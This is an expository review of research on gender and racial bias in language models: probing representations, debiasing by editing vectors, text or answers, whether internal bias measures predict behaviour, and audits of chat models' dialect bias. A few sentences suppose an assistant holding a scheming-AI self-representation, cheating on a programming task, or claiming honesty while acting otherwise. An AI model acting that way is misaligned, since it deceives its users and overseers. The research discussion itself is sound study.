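Meade and colleagues observe that the benchmarks in their survey can show that a model is biased but never that it is unbiased. A model choosing at random, for example, would get a perfect 50 on StereoSet. Zhao and colleagues gave the same warning about WinoBias in 2018. A researcher who had tested BERT Large only on sentences like "A nurse is walking" would have seen a correlation fall from 0.56 to 0.06 and might reasonably have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, even though the model still treated real biographies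 much as before.

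## Inspecting the model's insides: bias left behind after the measure improves

A test like that can miss stereotypes that its sentences don't bring out, so researchers have also looked for leftover bias in the vectors inside the models. Bias in these internal representations is encoded bias, and bias in what a model writes or decides is expressed bias (many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"). Researchers usually measure encoded bias with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as gender, from the vectors alone.

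Researchers could usually still detect gender information inside a model after its bias score improved. How much remains depends on whether they edited the vectors, the text or the answers.

### One direction out of hundreds

The best-known inspection dates from the era of word embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two embeddings that other researchers had already debiased. Both debiasing methods relied on a gender direction, which comes from subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". With all vectors scaled to length 1, the bias of a word w is its projection on that direction:

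bias(w) = w · (he − she)

A positive score means that the word leans male, and a negative score means that it leans female.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method sets this projection to zero for neutral words. It also adjusts pairs of gendered words so that each neutral word is equally close to both words in a pair. The other method, GN-GloVe, came from a 2018 paper led by Jieyu Zhao, who also led the work on WinoBias. It changes the training objective to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector. Users then delete that number.

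Both methods greatly reduce the projection, but that changes little else. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1 and a similarity of 0.60, and each has a projection of −0.2 on a gender direction of length 1. Removing the direction from both gives a new similarity of

(0.60 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.56 / 0.96 ≈ 0.58

The two words are almost as close as before. An embedding typically has hundreds of dimensions, and this edit flattens one of them.

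Gonen and Goldberg measured the effect on real vocabularies. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original scores and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

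| Test | Vectors edited: before → after | Objective changed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers gender | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Bias and male neighbours, all words | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Bias and male neighbours, professions | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

Guessing would score about 50 percent on the first two tests. "Nurse", for example, was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Male first names also still had a statistically significant association with careers, mathematics and science in both embeddings.

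The clustering figures probably overstate how much stereotype was left. The most female words in one of the vocabularies included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", which any good embedding should keep together. This objection applies less to the results for professions, which also show most of the old pattern surviving. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program for screening CVs, for example, could learn from past decisions to favour some male-leaning words and extend the preference to others.

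This paper tested two debiasing methods, one that changed the vectors and one that changed the training objective. Neither changed the training text, so the paper didn't test whether rebalancing a corpus works, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that rebalancing fails. Stories about AI do change the text, so the paper's result is only indirect evidence about them.

### Editing the text instead

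Later in 2019, Hall Maudslay and colleagues, including Gonen, ran the same kinds of test on embeddings trained on edited text. They scored the clusters from 0 (no relation to gender) to 1 (a perfect match). After they swapped first names in the text, the score fell by 58 percent on a news corpus (to 0.42) and 39 percent on Wikipedia (to 0.61), an average of 49 percent.

Giving the same 5,000 names to the vector-editing method lowered the clustering score by only 11 percent on the news and 1 percent on Wikipedia, which suggests that the longer list alone does not explain the improvement from swapping names. Swapping names in running text probably works better because it changes which words appear near thousands of neutral words, while editing vectors only moves the words themselves. This is the best evidence in the debiasing record that edits to text can reach indirect associations if they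 cover enough of the text.

Editing the text also did less damage than editing the vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the embeddings on analogies in which gender belongs, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the news corpus, the error rate was 9.3 percent for the unedited embedding and 27.1 percent for the best vector-edited one. The embeddings trained on swapped text had slightly lower error rates than the unedited one.

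But even with the names swapped, a classifier could recover the original gender of 88.9 percent of the strongly gendered words on Wikipedia. This is compatible with the clustering result. A clustering algorithm groups words by their largest differences, so its score falls once gender is no longer the main thing that separates them. A classifier is trained specifically to predict gender, so it can combine many small traces of it.

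Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise on transformers in *How Far Can It Go?*, inspecting the BERT and ALBERT models that Webster and colleagues had pretrained on gender-swapped text. They trained a probe on explicitly gendered words, such as "queen" and "uncle", then applied it to words that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "softball" and "engineer", in sentences with no explicitly gendered words. If the probe can predict the stereotyped gender of "softball", it has found an association in the model, because the sentence doesn't supply one. The ideal accuracy is 0.5, which is chance.

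They then fine-tuned each model to identify professions from biographies and measured the average gap between men and women in how often it recognised a profession correctly.

| Model | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | Gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original text | 0.78 | 0.135 |
| BERT, with swaps | 0.75 | 0.132 |
| ALBERT, original text | 0.83 | 0.138 |
| ALBERT, with swaps | 0.63 | 0.142 |

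The swaps hardly changed what the probe could detect in BERT but removed much of the stereotype in ALBERT. Even so, ALBERT's gap on biographies didn't close. The margins of error on the gaps are 0.02 to 0.03, so none of these differences means much. The biographies used for fine-tuning had their own biases, which the models could learn. When the researchers also swapped genders in the biographies, the gap fell modestly, to about 0.116 in both models.

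Tokpo and colleagues also tested a method that removes a gender direction from a transformer's finished representations. In BERT, the probe's accuracy fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, but its average confidence, measured as distance from an even guess, fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The edit made the traces of gender much fainter, but the probe could still detect them, and a later classifier could amplify them again.

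A newer comparison suggests that it matters when the swaps happen. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a probe can learn to read a person's gender from biographies. The probe learns from a small batch, predicts the next batch, learns from that one too, and so on. Good predictions early on mean that fewer bits are needed to record everyone's gender. The compression score is, in effect,

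bits needed without the model ÷ bits needed with the probe's predictions

so a higher score means that gender is easier to read. In the last layer of BERT Large, the score was 23.08 for the ordinary model and 11.98 for one trained on swapped text from the start. Adding the swapped text only after ordinary pretraining brought it down to just 20.34. No method they tried removed gender from every layer.

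This result may be compatible with the Pythia experiment, where changing the pronouns in the last 7 percent of training was enough to reverse stereotyped answers. Pythia's score came from answers, while this one comes from a probe, and a late edit might well change answers more than representations. The late edits may also have involved much less text than the full retraining did, so the comparison favours starting early but doesn't show that timing alone is responsible.

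### Retraining the last layer

A classifier built on a transformer has two parts. The transformer turns a biography into numbers, and a final layer uses those numbers to predict a profession. If balanced data makes the classifier fairer, the improvement could come from either part.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) separated rebalancing's effect on the model's internal representations from its effect on the final layer. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies after dropping examples until each profession had equal numbers of women and men. Then they froze the transformer, discarded the final layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies. Their bias score, a correlation across professions, is high if the model recognises women better than men in mostly female professions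 and worse in mostly male ones.

Balancing cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but with the new final layer it went back up to 0.70. A model that had never seen balanced data had a correlation of 0.78 after the same retraining, so nearly all of the improvement had disappeared.

In a second experiment, Orgad and colleagues left the pretrained transformer unchanged and trained only a final layer, once on the original biographies and once on balanced ones. The correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with the balanced data, so a model can look almost free of this bias even when its transformer has not changed.

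Some of the bias would return in any model that can still tell a woman's biography from a man's, since the new layer learned from unbalanced examples, but the amount varied with the kind of edit. Removing names and gendered words from the training biographies lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.70, and after retraining it was 0.71. This edit had also made gender much harder for a probe to read, with a compression score of 1.70 against 4.12 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Dropping examples had lowered the correlation more but changed the model's insides much less.

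Counterfactual data augmentation had a more lasting effect, though on a different task. Orgad and colleagues added gender-swapped copies to the training data of a coreference system and tested it on WinoBias. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 6.6 points to 2.3, and rose only to 3.7 after they retrained the last layer. Without the swaps, the retrained system had a gap of 6.1. When they also replaced names with placeholders, the gap was 2.4 before retraining and 2.9 after.

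Training on gender-swapped pairs discourages a model from using gender at all, while dropping examples balances the counts but leaves the text of the remaining biographies unchanged. This may be why the effect of swapping lasted longer, although the tasks and scores are too different for a strict comparison.

An AI assistant gets further training after any pretraining or midtraining on stories. If the stories changed only the last step from representation to answer, later training that rewards something else could easily undo their effect.

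### Training the answers

Gender-swapping edits the text a model reads in training, but chatbot developers more often train the model's own answers by fine-tuning it on examples of good ones. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open chatbots this way, using more than 12,000 examples adapted from bias benchmarks and a similar dataset. Most of their detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

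They gave the model openings such as "My friend is a nurse", collected 60 continuations for each profession, and had a larger model label the person in each as female, male or neutral. The score for a profession is

(female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

Before fine-tuning, "electrician" scored −0.90: out of 60 continuations, male ones outnumbered female ones by 54. After fine-tuning, it scored −0.17, and male continuations outnumbered female ones by about 10. The model's general ability stayed about the same.

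To summarise a whole group of professions, Bouchouchi and colleagues used a polarisation score. With μ as the average score over the group, it is the average over professions of

|score − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

This score is high when the model treats some jobs as female and others as male. A model that writes "he" for everyone would score zero.

Both formulas count neutral continuations as unbiased, and fine-tuning made the continuations more neutral. One about a secretary, for example, changed from "she" to "they". A model can learn to write "they" and still tend to pick "she" for a secretary when it has to choose between "she" and "he".

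Several results suggest that this is roughly what happened. Bouchouchi and colleagues computed a gender direction inside the model and measured how widely the professions spread along it. The spread shrank somewhat after fine-tuning but remained larger than along random directions. When they told the fine-tuned model to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time, polarisation returned to about its original level or higher.

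The 1950s instruction is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a request for stereotypes, which even a perfectly fair model could supply from its knowledge of history. The model's response shows that fine-tuning did not erase the associations, but not that the model relies on them when nobody asks for them.

Two everyday tasks are more informative because their prompts don't mention gender roles. In short texts written for people learning English, fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. A text about a librarian called Emily became one about librarians in general, with the pronoun "they". In bedtime stories, fine-tuning brought no improvement. In the published examples, the nurse is called Luna before fine-tuning and Emma afterwards.

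Much of the difference is probably because a bedtime story needs a character, who usually needs a name and a pronoun. The training examples had taught the model a way to avoid choosing a gender, but that is hard to avoid in a story. Someone who had tested only sentence completions and language exercises would have missed the difference.

### Information that is present and information that is used

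A fair objection is that the gender information a probe finds inside a model may be knowledge of the world that the model ought to have. A useful model has to represent that kings are men and be able to say who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. It should probably also represent that most nurses are women.

The objection is right about some of the evidence. Biographies contain names and pronouns, so a probe that detects gender in them is often detecting what the text states. Orgad and colleagues found that even an untrained RoBERTa had a compression score of 5.61 on biographies. Tokpo and colleagues' probe on words like "softball" avoids this problem, because nothing in the sentence reveals a gender. But even that probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

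In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. Their method trains a probe to detect the information, deletes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats until simple probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer. If the model was using the information, its performance should then get worse.

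They tried this on grammatical properties in BERT. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Deleting that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at about 94 percent. When they deleted information about detailed parts of speech, such as whether a word is a plural noun, accuracy fell from 94 to 12 percent. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could detect a property had no significant relation to how much deleting it affected BERT's word-prediction accuracy.

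Removing a property can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to that property, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first deleted the same number of directions, chosen at random. For parts of speech, this lowered accuracy to 56 percent, so a good part of the fall came from deleting that many directions, whichever they were. The second gave the property back to the model and retrained the layer above. Accuracy recovered to 93 percent, which suggests that the deletion had mostly removed what they intended.

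The same distinction applies to Turner's hypothesis, which is about the assistant's role, not what the model knows. A probe would probably find a representation of a scheming AI in any model that has read science fiction. To learn whether the assistant uses that representation, researchers would have to remove or alter it and see whether the assistant's behavior changes.

For gender, Bouchouchi and colleagues did run a removal test. At every layer and every word, they replaced the model's representation h with

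h − (h · v) v

where v is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. In the original Llama model, polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as fine-tuning had brought it. In the fine-tuned model under the 1950s instruction, it fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Removal also reduced the bias in bedtime stories. So the model had been using this information to choose genders, and what was left after fine-tuning helped to bring the bias back.

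The experiment measured only direct association, because the larger model that labelled the continuations looked only for explicit signs of gender, such as "she" or "father". A model could stop writing "she" for nurses but still describe them as gentle, and the score wouldn't change. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Gonen and Goldberg, who found that gender survives the removal of one direction. Removing the direction might also simply make gendered pronouns harder to produce, and the published comparisons don't include the removal of a random direction.

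Hiring decisions avoid the problem with pronouns because the answer is only yes or no. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had chatbots screen CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts warned against bias.

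In the open models, they then moved each representation to a neutral midpoint:

h − (h · u − b) u

Here u is the direction for race or gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. Differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percent in every case and usually below 1 percent. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in a separate set of machine-written scenarios, so the edit wasn't tailored to the CVs. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, such as Morehouse or Emory. That is good evidence that the models were inferring race and using it in their decisions.

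Moving representations to a midpoint did less damage than deleting the direction, which had left some models, such as Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers. The midpoint method still lowered Gemma 3 models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 1 and 3.7 percent.

Knowledge and stereotype are also hard to separate. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) edited the weights of Llama models to weaken gender stereotypes, as in "The salesperson laughed because", while keeping factual gender, as in "The king laughed because". They estimated how strongly each affected the model's choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 3 8B, the effect of stereotype fell from 0.26 to 0.14. The effect of factual gender also fell, from 0.33 to 0.21, although they had designed the method to protect it. Without that protection, the effect of stereotype fell to 0.08 and that of factual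 gender to 0.16.

A model does not necessarily become fairer when it represents a group less. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that aligned models often fail to represent race where it is relevant, and that they show more bias than unaligned models on tests of implicit association.

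## Correlation studies: how well internal measures predict behaviour

If the bias inside a model reliably predicted its behaviour, developers could inspect each model once instead of testing it in every application. Much early debiasing research assumed that it did, without checking.

To check how well an internal measure predicts behaviour, researchers collect many models or word embeddings that differ in how biased they are. They score each one on the internal measure and on a task, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation r of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A negative correlation means that models with less bias on the internal measure tend to show more bias on the task. r² is the share of the variation in one score that a linear relation with the other accounts for.

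### The association test

The internal measure in much of this work is the Word Embedding Association Test, which George and colleagues used to check the effects of gender-swapping. Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues designed it in 2017 to mimic a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It needs two sets of target words, T₁ and T₂ (male and female jobs, say), and two sets of attribute words, A₁ and A₂ (words like "he" and words like "she"). Each target word t gets a score:

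s(t) = average of cos(t, a) over A₁ − average of cos(t, a) over A₂

The result of the test is the effect size:

(average of s over T₁ − average of s over T₂) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Suppose "engineer" scores 0.2, "mechanic" 0.1, "receptionist" −0.1 and "nurse" −0.2. The first two average 0.15 and the last two −0.15, and the standard deviation of all four is about 0.158, so the effect size is 0.30 / 0.158 ≈ 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If a debiasing method halves all four scores, the difference between the averages and the standard deviation also halve, so the effect size is still 1.9. The test measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, which is not quite the same as how strong the associations are.

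Researchers first used the test to show that embeddings contain human-like biases. They later used it to judge debiasing methods, which assumes that a lower score means a fairer system.

### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made many versions of each, some less biased than the original and some more. For some versions, they edited the training text, dropping sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce bias, or sentences that went against one to increase it. For others, they edited the vectors, for example by pulling "she" and "analyst" closer together.

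The researchers then put each version into a coreference system or a hate speech detector and measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

The clearest relationship was in coreference, tested on WinoBias. The association score had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. In Spanish, there was no overall relationship for hate speech against women or migrants.

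English hate speech showed no overall relationship, but on recall the direction depended on what the researchers edited. A lower association score tended to go with a smaller gap when they edited the vectors and a larger gap when they edited the text. Judging the rebalanced text by the association test would therefore have favoured versions with larger recall gaps.

Superficial edits of the kind Gonen and Goldberg exposed probably don't explain this, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose methods that also move a word's neighbours, and checked that the clusters of words had changed.

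### The choice of test sentences

Word embeddings were already old technology by 2022, when Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. For each model and measure, they calculated how much the scores varied between groups, such as racial groups. They then correlated the variation on internal measures with the variation in tasks such as detecting toxic comments and completing sentences from Wikipedia.

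Most of the correlations were weak. For stereotypes, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

But some of the measures tested different things. One internal measure, a version of the association test for transformers, compared how close each group's words were to pleasant and unpleasant words, while the task measured toxicity in the completed sentences. For gender, the correlation between the two was 0.21. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones, it rose to 0.91. This large increase comes from only about a dozen models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text. For race, the correlation stayed at 0.41 after the same change.

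*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found that internal measures often disagree even with one another. To score a word in a transformer, researchers have to put it in a sentence, and they usually pick bland ones that shouldn't affect the result. Delobelle and colleagues used different bland sentences to rank 20 random sets of professions by bias, and the rankings often differed. The scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" had a slightly negative correlation, even though the two sentences use the same words.

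Part of the problem was that many researchers used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, when the vector for the profession itself gave more consistent results. Delobelle and colleagues compared internal measures with the gender gap on biographies in five models. A version of the association test that uses the word's own vector was among the measures that correlated strongly with the gap, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly.

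*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) isolated the effect of the test sentences. Earlier work by Orgad and colleagues had found that compression, a measure of how easily a probe can read gender from a model, correlated with bias in identifying professions. Across models trained on original, balanced and scrubbed biographies, r² was 0.567 for one of the bias measures when both scores came from the same biographies. Orgad and Belinkov then kept the models and the bias scores but calculated compression on WinoBias sentences. r² fell to 0.025, so compression on those sentences barely predicted bias on the biographies.

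The task score can be just as sensitive to how it is measured. Orgad and Belinkov tested the same classifier on the ordinary biographies and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. On the ordinary test set, the precision gap in favour of women correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in the profession. On the balanced sets, the correlation was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method.

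A made-up example shows how the sign can flip. Suppose a test set has 90 female nurses and 10 male nurses. The classifier recognises 81 of the women and 8 of the men, and it also labels as nurses 10 women and 5 men who aren't. Its precision is 81/91, or 89 percent, for women and 8/13, or 62 percent, for men. If we count each male nurse nine times, so that there are 90 of each, precision for men becomes 72/77, or 94 percent. The gap now favours men, although the classifier hasn't changed.

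### Matching the words

A weak correlation could therefore mean that encoded bias has little to do with behaviour, or only that the two tests measure bias about different things. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the tests used by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues were mismatched in this way. One of their association tests compares mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about jobs, and an embedding can easily be biased about one and not the other.

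Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding, but took the words for the association test from the task. For WinoBias, they used its male and female jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her".

| Task | Correlation with the standard words | Correlation with matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
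| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the words produced a very strong correlation where there had been none, with both word2vec and fastText. Matching made little difference for hate speech.

The coreference result is real but narrower than it looks, because Katô and Miyao also changed which words they debiased. In the matched runs, they edited associations between gender and the jobs in WinoBias, measured those associations, and tested the system on the same jobs. In the other runs, they edited words about careers, mathematics and the arts, so the bias about WinoBias jobs may not have varied much. The experiment shows that the association test works when the edit, the measure and the task all concern the same few words, but it's weaker evidence that an internal measure can predict behaviour on anything else.

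Katô and Miyao offer a plausible reason why hate speech detection is different. A WinoBias question requires a model to match a pronoun to one of two jobs, which is almost what the association test measures. A tweet that contains a hateful word may be quoting it or condemning it, so the detector has to consider the rest of the tweet. Most of what people want from an assistant is more like judging the tweet than matching the pronoun.

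More recent work on chatbots also finds some agreement when the internal and behavioural tests are similar. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared stereotypes about women in the vectors of BERT and two versions of Llama 2 with those in the models' output. The correlation was 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.39 in BERT, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The base version of Llama 2 gave inconsistent results. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong correlation when they measured encoded and expressed bias with identical prompts.

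A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30 percent of the variation. Because it was measured within one model, it helps predict which stereotypes that model will express, but not whether a model with less encoded bias would express fewer of them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit. Names that a model represented as more feminine often raised the probability it gave to female-dominated jobs, but it was hard to use the representations to detect biased predictions reliably.

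### Whether an early repair survives later training

Most models go through more training after pretraining, so a repair to the pretrained model also has to last through that training. Under the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning. If so, repairing the pretrained model should help everyone who builds on it.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it to identify professions from more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed, and separately to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each profession, they measured the pretrained model's bias as

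log(p(she) / π(she)) − log(p(he) / π(he))

where p is the probability of a sentence such as "she is a surgeon" and π is the probability of the same sentence with the job hidden. Dividing by π corrects for any general preference for one pronoun.

The study then added random noise to the pretrained model's word vectors, removed a bias direction from its representations, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. None of these edits changed the pretraining text, so the study is only indirect evidence about rebalancing a corpus.

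After fine-tuning on biographies, the changes had almost no effect. Even after the vector edit, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. A model with no pretraining, trained only on the biographies, had gender gaps across professions that correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce nearly the same pattern of bias.

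Yet bias before and after fine-tuning did correlate in the ordinary model, at 0.43 across professions and 0.59 across the identity terms in the toxicity task. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the possible causes. A 10 percent increase in the share of women's biographies in a profession was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in how well the classifier recognised women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the vector edit had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in the same measure. Most of the correlation arose because the same stereotypes appear in both the general text and the biographies.

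This suggests fixing the task data, but the gaps hardly changed when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each profession. Orgad and colleagues had seen a large improvement from similar balancing, and one likely reason is that their biographies still contained names and pronouns, which a model learns to ignore when trained on balanced data. Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns, which left mostly indirect evidence of gender, and balancing the counts doesn't remove that.

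In the toxicity task, pretraining mattered more. The pretrained model's classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. When the researchers removed every mention of the identity terms from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. Without pretraining, the correlation after the same removal was 0.09. So the pretrained model relied on what it had learned from the web when the task data no longer mentioned the group. The model without pretraining could learn the bias from even a few mentions.

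Other studies found that some debiasing does carry over to new tasks. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model with a method that reduces bias, then fine-tuned it again on a new task. According to Steed and colleagues, the first round of fine-tuning can reduce bias in later tasks. Jin and colleagues trained the change into the model, whereas Steed and colleagues altered a model's vectors or weights from outside, and a trained change may well last longer. But training on edited text doesn't always reduce bias in later tasks. The gender-swapped pretraining that Tokpo and colleagues examined left the gap on biographies about the same.

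Prompting adapts a model without further training, so no task data can overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) tested models such as Mistral and Falcon and found that, in contrast to the fine-tuning results, bias in the pretrained model carried over to the prompted one.

Differences in the later training data explain some of the conflict between these results. If that data contains many associations with a group that help with the task, it can largely determine the outcome. If it contains few, the pretrained associations still affect the model's behaviour. For stories about AI, the later training would be post-training. Stories may matter little in situations that post-training covers thoroughly, such as refusing an obviously harmful request, and much more in situations that it rarely or never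 includes.

### From pretraining text to a chatbot's answers

When a model's training data is public, researchers can trace a stereotype from the training text to the model's answers. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Can Bias Go?* with OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained on Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. They then collected more than three million texts from the base model and two post-trained versions.

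The base model's answers correlated strongly with the corpus and exaggerated its imbalance. On average, the share of texts about women was 8.5 percentage points lower in its answers than in the corpus. Post-training on example answers raised the share to 10.5 points above the corpus, and further training on people's or models' preferences between answers raised it to 27 points above. The correlation with the corpus fell to moderate or low.

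The preference data still contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance averaged 20.4 percent in the rejected answers and 12.8 percent in the accepted ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training pushed the model away from the rejected answers, which could carry it past balance even though neither set was balanced.

The old pattern persisted after post-training, which changed the model's overall gender lean far more than it changed the order of the occupations. In the version with preference training, the share of women rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 7 in installation and repair. Late balancing had a similar effect in the image models of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues.

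Some of the shift may come from how it was measured. The base model completed sentences such as "On a typical day, the plumber ...", while the other versions answered requests to describe a person. Thaler and colleagues also discarded texts with no gendered words or with both kinds, so if a model learned to write "they" instead, those texts would be excluded and would not change its score.

### Reading a correlation

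Many of these studies are so small that they could easily miss a real but moderate relationship. With five models, as in the biography comparison by Delobelle and colleagues, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, and with 19 models it has to be above about 0.46. A weak result therefore doesn't prove that internal measures are useless.

A measure that correlates strongly with behaviour ranks models in roughly the right order, but a model with a perfect score can still be biased. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, where the correlations reached 0.91, an embedding with an association score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

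Cao and colleagues compared ready-made models that had not been debiased. Those models differ in size, design and training text, any of which could affect both scores, so even a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that lowering the internal score would make a model less toxic. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, and Katô and Miyao, changed the bias themselves, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. But editing the text or the vectors can also affect task results in ways other than by changing the bias.

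A weak correlation is also compatible with a strong causal effect. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions by editing the model's representations, so the information they edited clearly affected the decisions. An association score based on a word list could miss such an effect because it doesn't measure whether the model uses the information in its decisions. The equivalent score for an assistant's self-model would measure how closely the model associates "AI" with "honest". That score might well predict how the model answers when asked whether AIs are honest, but predicting whether it will cheat on a programming task would probably require a measurement taken while it works on one.

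## Audits of chat models: racial and gender bias behind neutral answers

Researchers have also audited finished chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude. These audits provide the best evidence on race, which word-swapping handles poorly. They also compare what a model says about a group with how it treats people from that group. An assistant that describes itself as honest could have a similar gap between what it says and what it does. The audits don't test corpus rebalancing, however, because developers reduced the bias in these models mainly by training them on example answers and human feedback.

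### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and rate the speakers. They gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In one set, each of 2,019 tweets had a translation with the same meaning, so "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. For each text t and adjective x, the researchers measured

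P(x given "a person who says t tends to be")

and compared the results for the two dialects.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to pick typical traits of ethnic groups. The models' associations with speakers of African American English were more negative than any view of Black Americans recorded in those studies. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations with speakers of the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy", but they were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the researchers asked about African Americans directly.

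The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. They also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard.

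Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors to see whether a general bias against unusual English could explain some of the results, but neither accounted for them.

To see what human feedback changes, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, stated views about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while judgements based on dialect hardly moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between the two grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points, entirely because the stated views improved.

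This comparison covers only one pair of models and nine prompts, and the models may differ in other ways, so it can't rule out some effect of feedback on the hidden judgements. But Hofmann and colleagues plausibly suggest that feedback would miss them because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The feedback data would then have the same coverage problem as the rebalanced text.

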